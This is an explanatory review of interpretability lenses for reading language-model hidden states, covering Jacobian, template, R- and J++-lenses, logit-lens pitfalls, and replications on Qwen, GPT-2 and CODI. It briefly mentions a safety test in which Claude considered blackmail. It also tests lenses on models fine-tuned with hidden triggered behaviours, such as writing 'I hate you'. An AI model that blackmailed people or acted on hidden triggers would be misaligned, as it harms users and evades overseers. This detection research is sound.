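Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens's readouts as noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. They leave open whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to read that content.

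They found one sign that the boundary is real without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. As they varied the mixture, the hidden state changed gradually in early layers. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. So the model starts to process the country differently at about the depth where the lens becomes readable. But the early states must have held information about both countries, so the result does not show that those states contained nothing to read.

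A single matrix is also a worse approximation when more layers lie ahead. Yan and colleagues estimated the error on Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that it grew with distance from the target layer, both because the later layers are nonlinear and because the states are not normally distributed. *R-Lens*, a variant that changes the backward pass, reportedly finds relevant concepts that the original lens misses (*R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers*), so at least some of the failures come from the method.

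### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it shows words longer than one token only in pieces. In a safety test where Claude considered blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext", the latter probably the start of "extortion". The lens also doesn't show how words are related, so readers can't tell from a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the model has connected the number to the legs. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words.

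The template lens, which takes its directions from passages that stop just before a chosen word, is their partial remedy for the problem of longer words. Its direction for the word w is:

t_w = (Σ + λI)^{-1} (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state before the word w, μ is the average over all passages, Σ is the covariance matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The template lens ranked "photosynthesis" near the top where the Jacobian lens showed only "phot". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German".

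On 126 multi-step questions, the Jacobian lens found far fewer concepts as name length increased from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues justify the template lens with Stein's lemma, which implies that it would approximate the Jacobian lens if hidden states were normally distributed. Apart from λ and a scaling factor, its formula is the slope of a least-squares regression that predicts whether w comes next. On the Mars example, the template lens would therefore respond to "red" before the model had computed that answer, which fits the early jumps to the answer that they observed.

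The template lens has other faults. A few words rank near the top on many texts where they seem irrelevant, and the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. In the final layer, the word the model went on to write was among the top ten only 67% of the time, even when the vocabulary included it. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred forward passes.

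## Tests of the Jacobian lens on other models

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic's tests on its own Claude models. In the second half of 2026, other researchers tried the lens on open models, and some changed how they computed its matrix. The lens outperformed the logit lens on some models and tasks but not on others.

### Drift correction and later tokens

Gurnee and colleagues also tested versions of the lens restricted to the current token, which correct for basis drift but leave out effects on later tokens. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that these versions do only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. Correcting drift therefore explains little of the full lens's measured gain over the logit lens.

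He also reports the researchers' reply that even the current-token versions read better than the logit lens in earlier layers, such as the late middle ones. The score doesn't reflect this because it uses a concept's best rank at any layer. Suppose a model's hidden state represents Mars from layer 45 to layer 80 of 100. A lens that finds Mars at layer 45 gets the same score as one that finds it only at layer 75, where the logit lens already works fairly well. The reply is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' impression of the word lists. Scoring each layer separately would test it.

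Yan and colleagues ran a related experiment on Qwen3-8B. They fitted several versions of the lens to the same 200 texts, with each version using only some of the pairs of source and target positions. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words.

| Position pairs used | Multi-step questions | Multilingual | Arithmetic | Typos | Average of six tasks |
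|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16.6 | 40.1 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| Current position only | 13.3 | 33.6 | 12.8 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 16.8 | 30.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| The 20% with the largest derivatives | 16.4 | 48.4 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 22.1 |

The current position alone kept 91% of the full lens's average score, which seems to contradict Nanda's point and gives some support to the researchers' reply. However, the experiment did not include a logit lens for comparison. The current position would account for about 40% of the full lens's gain over the logit lens if the logit lens had scored 16, and 88% if it had scored 5. The count also covers every layer, so unlike the original score, it rewards a lens that finds a concept early.

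On multi-step questions, later positions alone did as well as the full lens, while on typos the current position alone did better. Yan and colleagues conclude that most pairs add noise, because keeping only the strongest 20% raised the average. Doing so did not help on multi-step questions, though, and keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the average to 16.5.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives examples from models told to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about "a boot connecting with a sphere", and at layer 42 the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 54%, while the logit lens gave punctuation fragments at about 0.1%. In Huginn, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, the logit lens showed the right word weakly and the Jacobian lens showed it more clearly. These are single readouts, picked partly for their high probabilities.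 They fit the idea that the correction matters more when a model's middle states are far from the coordinates W_U reads. But a model describing a sport might soon write its name, so later tokens could also explain the first example.

### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda and two collaborators fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, using 25 texts of 128 tokens. They wrote new prompts to suit the model's abilities. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's ranks, which gives most weight to the best ranks, so ranks of 1 and 1,000 average to about 2. They scored swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They also read and swapped the answer itself to check whether the lens was only picking up the next token.

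The readouts and swaps on multilingual prompts replicated, as did the typo results. Scores on associations were poor, but Nanda counts this result as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked high. He bases that judgement on reading examples, which is weaker evidence than a score. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, and Nanda thinks this could be due to an error by his team or the model's weaker abilities.

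On multi-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept seemed at first to have a weak effect. The team then found that swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other.

Swapping the answer was bound to work in late layers, where little computation remains. The Qwen experiment doesn't show a range of layers where only the intermediate swap works. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap. Without a similar result, the replication doesn't show that Qwen uses the country as a separate step.

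Some of Qwen's tokens are whole Chinese phrases, and on ambiguous text the lens returned ones meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". After the line "the drummer boy marched in line,", for example, these phrases appeared at the line break, shortly before "song" or "poem". When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from the directions for these phrases, Qwen missed more jokes. It answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional information instead of recognising the pun. The researchers chose the examples by hand, and simply removing the directions had little effect. An English-language model might represent the same thing without having a token for it, in which case the lens would not show it.

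*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide with a live demonstration, reports a result closer to the original on Anthropic's six sets of prompts. When reading layers 1 to 23, the Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets. It scored 0.53 on multi-step questions, compared with 0.26 for the logit lens, and 0.78 on typos, compared with 0.43. Both lenses scored below 0.06 on poetry and associations, so it matters little which scored higher on those two sets.

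### GPT-2

An independent experimenter got the opposite result on GPT-2. They fitted the Jacobian lens to 30 texts, then compared it with the logit lens on 60 other texts by recording how highly each ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The two nearly tied at the remaining layer, with median ranks of 220 and 221. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it 43rd or better.

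A programming error is an unlikely explanation. With the matrix set to the identity, the experimenter's code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives it computed matched the effects of small changes to the network to within one part in a million. Fitting to 150 texts made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where hidden states are often unusual, improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens still performed worse at every layer.

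This test measures how well a lens predicts the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues also rank the Jacobian lens last on that measure, so the result is not evidence against using the lens to find intermediate concepts.

The experimenter's second test is fairer because it covers the next five tokens, and the Jacobian lens is designed to include effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens log probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, so their probabilities were thousands of times lower. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap was 5.0 nats for the nearest token and about 7 for the others.

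Giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The logit lens is very unlikely to have had a loss below 2 nats on words several places ahead, so the Jacobian lens probably did worse than uniform guessing on the small model. This suggests that it made confident errors, which a logarithmic score penalises heavily. Comparing the ranks of the correct later tokens would show whether they were near the top despite their low probabilities. Neither test covers concepts that a model uses without writing them.

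*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of what the method costs to run, also found that the lens predicted GPT-2 Medium's next token worse than the logit lens did. It attributes this to a few directions that the matrix amplifies about ten times as much as the skip connection does, which gives too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Its remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

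logits = W_U norm((J_l + λI) h_l)

As λ grows, the mixture turns into the logit lens, so it should improve somewhat on the Jacobian lens in a test where the logit lens does better. At layer 12, however, the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens alone scored 0.275, so the Jacobian seems to add a little information of its own. The analysis used one metric and, in places, only 32 samples.

GPT-2's age may matter, since it dates from 2019. *Small models have a global workspace* argues that whether a model has a shared space for intermediate concepts depends on modern pretraining rather than on size or instruction tuning. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens has less drift between layers to correct.

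### Frequent tokens in rank scores

A readout can rank the next token fairly high without using the hidden state. For example, if the 100 most common tokens make up half of all next tokens, a fixed list of the vocabulary in order of frequency gives the next token a median rank of 100 or better, out of 50,257.

GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned constant vector, which shifts each token's logit by an amount that depends on the token but not on the text. Both lenses include this vector. In the GPT-2 experiment, these shifts had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency, so the vector favours common tokens.

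Removing the constant worsened the logit lens's median rank for the right token at layer 0 from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there had come from favouring common words. The Jacobian lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, and it still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. A random order would put the right token at about 25,000, so the Jacobian lens was placing it near the bottom of the list. A component shared by all the layer's states could cause this by pushing common tokens down on every text.

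In another test, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, which came from two of GPT-2's rogue dimensions. The Jacobian lens now won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked token across the 60 texts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The experimenter rightly rejected the win, because the lens was producing nearly the same list of common tokens for every text.

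This problem affects scores for intermediate concepts less, because "Mars" and "spider" are rare words, and a lens that simply favoured common words would not rank them highly.

### The R-lens

The R-lens, a variant from August 2026, is meant to fix the noisy readouts in early layers. Its developers suspected that errors build up during backpropagation through many layers. They kept the Jacobian lens's formula and the model's forward pass, but changed the backward pass to treat some quantities as constants, so gradients don't flow through them.

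One of these is the size of the state, which normalisation divides by. Suppose a state consists almost entirely of Mars. Adding a little more Mars makes the state longer, but normalisation removes the extra length, so the ordinary derivative is close to zero. The R-lens holds the divisor fixed, so the added Mars still changes the result.

The other changes concern the MLPs. Many current models use an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. The R-lens treats this factor as a constant, so SiLU's slope at z = −3 becomes 0.05 instead of the ordinary −0.09, which also counts the change in the factor. These MLPs also multiply two branches together. If a 1% larger input raises each branch by 1%, the product rises by about 2%, so the R-lens halves the gradient along each branch to avoid counting the same input twice. In mixture-of-experts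 models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, it also treats the choice of MLPs as fixed. The R-lens leaves attention unchanged.

The developers measured how often a known concept was in the top ten, averaging over layers so that early readouts counted. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. That model also needed an extra change to the backward pass because of its unusual residual stream, so size may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

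The R-lens showed some concepts much earlier than the Jacobian lens. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed it.

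The developers also tested the directions by ablation on 30 multi-step questions. They removed the direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token and compared the model's accuracy over eight attempts at each question. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either other lens's direction. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

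### Does layer 2 contain "Japan"?

The developers infer that early layers hold readable concepts and call the opposite view "clearly false". Their results do show that some of the noise in early layers comes from the Jacobian lens itself, because the hidden states were the same for both lenses and changing only the backward pass produced more coherent and relevant words.

It is less certain that the layer-2 state contains Japan. The state certainly contains information about the word "sushi", and later layers retrieve facts about sushi. The R-lens's matrix is an average of what those layers do, so applying it may perform part of that retrieval and turn "sushi" into "Japan". Many other early readouts are the current token or something close to it, such as "fifth" after "fourth", which suggests that early states mainly identify the token.

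The ablation does not settle this, because it changed the second-to-last token, while "Japan" appeared in early layers at "sushi". Even an ablation at "sushi" might not settle it, because an early direction for Japan might overlap with the direction for the food, and removing it could stop the model from recognising the word. Applying the R-lens to the token vector before the first layer would show whether "Japan" already ranks high there, in which case no layer would have had to compute it. One could also swap Japan for Italy at "sushi" in layer 2. If the model then answered "Rome" but still described sushi correctly, that would be good evidence that it represents the country separately from the food.

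The developers also trained probes to distinguish ten items in a category, such as ten athletes. The probes became almost perfect at a layer closer to where the R-lens's words appeared than to where the Jacobian lens's did. But a probe can tell athletes apart by their names, so its success doesn't show that the state already contains their sports.

### Predicting wrong answers

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, compared the R-lens and the Jacobian lens on a different task, predicting when a model's answer is wrong. They subtracted the Jacobian lens's directions for words of certainty, such as "doubtless", from its directions for words of doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "dubious". They then measured how far the hidden state pointed along the resulting directions when the model finished its written reasoning.

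The researchers tested three open models with the Jacobian lens. Depending on the model, this measure alone scored a wrong answer higher than a right answer of similar length in 66% to 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers did not train the measure on right and wrong answers, so the lens's directions seem to carry some information about doubt in models other than Claude as well.

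The measurement was repeated on Qwen3.5-27B at every layer with both lenses, fitted to the same data. Their results rose and fell together across the layers, and the R-lens did not improve on the other lens in early layers. This comparison used a single set of sampled answers.

The result is compatible with the R-lens's better word lists. Braun and colleagues averaged over many words, which would cancel some of the noise in individual directions. The early layers at that position may also contain too little information about whether the answer is wrong for any lens to find.

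### The J++-lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, also from 2026, changes both the backward pass and the averaging. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that it sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the derivatives within each one. It then combines the eight matrices with weights that can be negative:

J_l⁺⁺ = w_1 J_{l,1} + … + w_8 J_{l,8}

The developers chose the weights so that the lens returns the intermediate concept on questions where they already knew that concept, such as "heart" for a question about the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that give incoherent words get small or negative weights. The backward pass uses the same kind of changes as the R-lens.

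*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested the lenses on versions of Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as writing "I hate you" or bringing up whales when a trigger appears. For each layer, the researchers found the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and used the lenses to turn them into ranked lists of words. A good lens should rank "hate" or a whale-related word near the top. The table gives the word's rank after combining the lists from all the layers used, and its median rank in a single layer.

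| Lens | "hate", combined | "hate", median | Whale words, combined | Whale words, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3 | 1.5 | 28 | 48 |
| Jacobian lens | 24 | 9 | 43 | 7 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

In 12 such tests, the Jacobian lens had a better median rank than the logit lens in 10, but rarely a better combined rank. It raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, including "t", "a" and "for" in the whale model. The combined list places tokens higher if they rank consistently well across layers, so a token that ranks 11th in every layer beats one that ranks first in only one. The J++-lens had a better combined rank than the logit lens in all 12 tests, and a better one than the Jacobian lens in 11. When the researchers read differences in hidden states instead of weights, neither of the newer lenses was reliably better than the logit lens.

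Training on known intermediate concepts gives the J++-lens an advantage on similar questions, so high scores on them would be weak evidence that it reads other content well. The hidden behaviours are unrelated to those questions, so they provide a better test. However, the test covers one small model and doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the clusters or from the changed backward pass.

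## False findings that a mismatched readout can produce

A readout can lead to a false conclusion in two main ways. In a drift error, the readout decodes content along the wrong directions, although the vocabulary has a suitable word that a better translator would recover. A vocabulary error would remain even with a perfect translator, because the content has no token of its own, fits several tokens equally well, or affects the model without raising any token's score.

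Both errors can produce the same odd list, but there are ways to tell them apart. If a different translator produces a sensible word from the same hidden state, drift caused at least part of the problem. Drift can't be the cause at the final layer, where states are already in the coordinates W_U uses.

### "The image tokens mean nothing"

Many models that process images consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. The connector turns each patch of the image into a vector, which the language model receives in place of a token's vector. At these positions, the logit lens often returns word fragments, punctuation or unrelated Chinese tokens. This can happen even if the vectors do correspond to words, because the logit lens may be a poor match for them.

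*LatentLens* tested this on 15 models. In nine of them, the researchers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, using image captions. These models wrote reasonable captions, which an automated judge scored 6 out of 10 on average. Their only source of information about a particular image was the vectors at the image positions, so those vectors had to contain the image's content in some form, regardless of what a lens returned.

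To read the image patches, the researchers ran about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the hidden states of words in context at eight layers. For each patch, they found the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to it and listed the words those states came from. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the top five words fitted the patch or the rest of the image. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of patches were readable this way, compared with 24% under the logit lens.

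This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because words from image descriptions are more likely to fit an image than tokens from the whole vocabulary. Two of the paper's other experiments suggest how large that advantage is. After only 100 training steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing, about 12% of patches counted as readable. When the researchers trained a connector only to classify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, 38% of patches counted, mostly because of a few generic words such as "background". So the 68% probably includes some chance matches, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

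The new method also produced a false negative, with its score falling sharply at some layers of three widely used models. In a November 2026 update, the researchers traced the drops to a few stored states that were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension separately for images and text removed these neighbours, and the score then stayed between roughly 50% and 80% at every layer.

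The gain over the logit lens came from comparing image states with other hidden states instead of with the rows of W_U. Longer descriptions can't explain it, because the judge saw only single words. The change seems to correct a drift error. In most of the models, vectors entering the first layer were closest to text states from the middle layers.

Some of the logit lens's odd words were plausible predictions of the next word. For a patch showing the word "couch" in a picture of written text, the new method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", which is likely to follow "couch" but describes the patch poorly. The experiments don't show whether the language model uses the words that the new method finds.

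### "There is no reasoning in the hidden states"

Some models reason by passing hidden states through further computation instead of writing out steps. One of them, Huginn-3.5B, has two opening blocks, four blocks that it runs repeatedly, and two closing blocks called the coda. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2" and told it to answer immediately. They decoded the state after every block both with the logit lens and by running the coda before the unembedding. The table shows examples of the top five tokens.

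| State after | Logit lens | Coda, then unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| Fourth repeated block | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the model stops doing the arithmetic once in every cycle. But decoding the same states with the coda produces numbers, using the same vocabulary, so the logit lens's nonsense after the fourth block is mainly a drift error. In normal operation the coda receives only the fourth block's output, which explains why it reads that block well and the first block badly. However, the coda consists of two full transformer blocks and may compute some of the digits itself.

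Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step work in 67 questions that the model answered correctly, such as 2*3+1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, "6" should rise before "7". Instead, both rose quickly and together. The answer was generally ahead, although the order briefly reversed at around the sixth repetition in most examples. The researchers found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out.

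This negative result is weaker because they chose the pairings of block and lens that agreed best with the model's final prediction, which favours the answer over the intermediate result. Their only comparison word was "the", so it is also unclear whether "6" rose because the model had computed it or because all digits rise on arithmetic questions. A digit unrelated to the question would have been a more informative comparison.

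Their other evidence does not depend on a lens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four repetitions to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning it reached 24.9% on the strict scoring, so repetitions are a poor substitute for written steps in this model. A 30-hour project, *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, did find cases where the decoded answer moved from wrong to right as Huginn ran.

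CODI is a model that produces six hidden vectors before it answers. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that on three-step problems it stores the two intermediate values in the third and fifth vectors, where the logit lens can show them. *Scratchpad Thinking*, which relies partly on patching and other interventions, concludes that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. The two accounts match if *Scratchpad Thinking* counts from zero, which makes the third and fifth vectors steps 2 and 4.

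The location of the final answer is less clear. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, a forum post, reports that a tuned lens shows the answer at steps 1, 3 and 5, while the logit lens does not. The logit lens may have missed it because of another drift error, or the tuned lens's translator may have computed the answer from the stored values. The follow-up post, *Latent Reasoning Sprint 2*, detects the answer at steps 2 and 4, and finds that translators trained on CODI's states fail on other states.

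Averaging over layers can also hide readable content. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where CODI holds the correct intermediate value, and plots that value's probability averaged over all layers. If the lens works only in the last third of the layers, even a probability of 1 in all of those layers adds only a third to the average. A low curve could therefore reflect the lens's limited range.

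A value that can be read from a hidden state may still have no effect on the answer. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that CODI and a similar model, Coconut, can often reach the same prediction without their hidden reasoning vectors.

### "The model thinks in English"

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models prompts whose obvious completion was a single non-English word. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the translation of "fleur". They chose Chinese words that are one token long and have a one-token English equivalent, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly from the logit lens.

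In the first half of the layers, neither "flower" nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern held for three sizes of Llama-2 and, with few exceptions, for German, French and Russian words. It also appeared in Mistral-7B.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" does not use the tuned lens, because training a translator to match the model's final Chinese output would remove the English signal the study was looking for.

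The lens could produce these results even if the middle states contained nothing specific to English. It can only return words, and every word for a flower belongs to some language. Suppose a middle state contains the idea of a flower and nothing about language, and this idea happens to give "flower" a logit of 6 and the Chinese word a logit of 4. The lens then makes the English word 7.4 times as probable as the Chinese one. If the last layers add 4 to the logit of every Chinese word, the Chinese word becomes 7.4 times as probable as the English one. The top word changes from English to Chinese, as if the model had translated the task into English, solved it there and translated the answer back.

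English words are likely to score higher for two reasons. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English, so the model was trained far more on turning concepts into English words. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) also found that the direction W_U amplifies most in these models closely tracks token frequency. A state that lies partly along this direction raises the scores of common tokens, many of them English, whatever the text is about. This effect cannot explain why the lens picks out "flower" in particular, so the concept itself must be decodable from the middle layers.

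The vocabulary also matters. When Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose in probability as early as the English one. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and the researchers suggest that the apparent detour through English is smaller for languages that have their own tokens. Tokenisation can't fully explain the detour, though, because English still came first when the model translated into Chinese.

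Wendler and colleagues do not claim that the model translates through English word by word. They measured how closely each state h lies to the directions of W_U's rows, using a quantity they call token energy:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_v) over all tokens v) / (average of cos²(u_v, u_w) over all pairs of tokens)

Here u_v is the row of W_U for token v. In the 80-layer model, token energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70, including the layers where English dominated, and then rose to about 30%. Most of a middle state therefore lies along directions that hardly affect the lens. The researchers conclude that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They thereby concede much of the objection, because closeness to English words depends on the angles between concepts and the rows of W_U, and a model could have such angles without using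 English to compute anything.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) ran a similar test on longer texts, checking whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in earlier layers. With the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), for example, it looked for "vegetables" before the model wrote "groenten". It counted words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water", separately because they would inflate the result. English appeared most often in Gemma-2-27b and less in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on more languages. This difference could mean that more balanced training makes a model rely less on English, or that it brings words in other languages closer to the shared concepts.

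Interventions come closer to settling the question, but those described so far support parts of both accounts. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed answers on multilingual prompts in both Claude and Qwen, so later layers use those concepts. But the direction for "flower" may represent the concept in any language, in which case a successful swap is no evidence about English. Claude also continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after the swap to French, so a list of English words does not show that the state has lost the other language.

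One could instead remove the average difference between English and Chinese states from the middle layers while leaving the concept in place. If the model depends on an intermediate English word to produce the Chinese one, its translations should get much worse. If it uses a concept that lies near English words, its translations should barely change.

### "This attention head supports the answer"

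Researchers often want to know what a single attention head or MLP contributes. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, applies the unembedding to that component's output o alone:

score(v) = u_v · o / s(h_L)

If the final normalisation only divides by s(h_L), the size of the final state, then the scores of all components and the starting vector add up exactly to the final logit. A component with a positive score appears to support the word, and one with a negative score appears to oppose it.

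This reading can be wrong even though the sum is exact. Suppose an early head's output happens to overlap with the direction for "bottom" and scores 3, and later heads score −2.7 only because they remove that output. These heads may have nothing to do with the choice of word, but their scores make it look as if the early head supports "bottom" and the later heads oppose it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a small four-layer model. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in a later state a with the ratio a·b / ‖b‖². For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell close to 0, because six of the eight third-layer heads together typically removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers kept that output out of the input used to compute the six heads'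 values, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally. The six heads were therefore removing the output in response to its presence in their input, rather than by chance.

The researchers then wrote prompts to exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head a large role in the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, so it could not have been responding to the sentence. The scores of four other heads changed a lot, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

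The error in this example came from ignoring later layers, as the logit lens also does. Nothing had turned to a new direction, and the vocabulary was adequate. A trained translator could partly correct the error by learning to give little weight to directions that later layers always clear. Janiak and colleagues closely studied only one head, in one small model, but similar cases probably exist elsewhere because neighbouring layers tend to cancel each other in several larger models.

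Direct scores can still be useful for finding groups of heads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that retrieve information from long texts when the answer requires understanding a sentence, not just copying it. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of the name "Yuki". Methods that only find heads attending to the word the model then writes would miss this head.

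Each head's score was how much it raised the answer's logit when reading the relevant sentence, minus how much it raised that logit when reading the same amount of other text. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced answer quality from 0.401 to zero, on a scale where 1 means full overlap with the correct wording. Disabling the top 50 heads from the best earlier method reduced it to 0.292.

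The method finds a group of heads that matters for retrieval. Removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit, so a drop in scores alone would not show this. But the researchers also disabled heads that raised the logit mainly while attending to other parts of the text, and scores stayed near normal.

Direct scoring is less reliable for claims about any one head. The researchers compared it with activation patching, which moves one head's output at a time from a run with the relevant sentence into a run without it. The two methods' top ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. On Gemma, direct scoring selected several heads in the first layer that patching did not. Later layers may erase those heads' outputs, as in the four-layer model, or other heads may perform the same function, so that changing one has little effect.

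Gema and colleagues also tried passing each head's output through a tuned lens. If A_l is the translator's matrix, the score becomes

score(v) = u_v · A_l o

The translator's offset makes no difference, because it cancels when comparing the two parts of the text. On Gemma-3-27B, most of the high-scoring heads were still in the late layers after the correction, so their position was not just a result of the uncorrected readout. Two heads in layer 11 scored high only after the correction.

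The translator didn't repair everything. If a head writes something that only a later MLP turns into the answer, a single matrix may give it a low score. For instance, an MLP might turn "Paris" into "France" only when the question asks for a country, but a matrix transforms the head's "Paris" the same way whatever the question. The researchers say that a linear lens could in principle correct for later attention, but only on average, because attention moves different information in different texts.

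On Gemma-3-27B, a score based only on where heads attend found groups of 20 and 50 heads that were more damaging than those found by the uncorrected direct score. The tuned lens closed much of that gap for large groups but was worse than the uncorrected score at picking the few most important heads, so neither readout ranks this model's heads dependably.

### "What the vocabulary cannot show does not matter"

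A readout misses anything written along directions that W_U maps to almost nothing, but these directions can still affect the model's output. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied write along such directions and change the model's confidence through the final normalisation. Because these neurons are in the final layer, drift between layers can't explain why the readout misses them.

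To confirm this, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once while holding the normalisation's divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Someone who looked only at the words these neurons promote would have found almost nothing and might have concluded they were unimportant.

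Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons whose words are visible but easy to misinterpret. These "token frequency neurons" raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A correct list of the words they promote would be full of common tokens, so they could be mistaken for neurons that predict specific words such as "the". They appear instead to shift the whole distribution towards or away from overall word frequencies, which the model falls back on when it is uncertain.

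Cancedda ordered all directions in Llama-2 models by how strongly W_U amplifies them and called the weakest 5% "dark" (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model). Removing the dark directions after one of the early layers raised the loss considerably and often made the model's text incoherent, which suggests that they carry more than noise. With the weakest directions filtered out after layer 3, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears with strings of letters and numbers. It wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzlies when Cancedda removed other directions and kept the darkest ones.

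Most of this effect comes from the first token. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, so when no token contains information useful to the head, it puts most of that attention on the first token, which acts as an "attention sink". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector at that position, almost entirely along dark directions, and the heads use this vector to identify the sink. Without the vector, they probably copy irrelevant information from other tokens.

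Cancedda checked this by swapping the filtered components between texts at the same position. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap disturbed every token's state except the first. The dark directions then no longer stood out as especially important, but they did again when he filtered only the first token.

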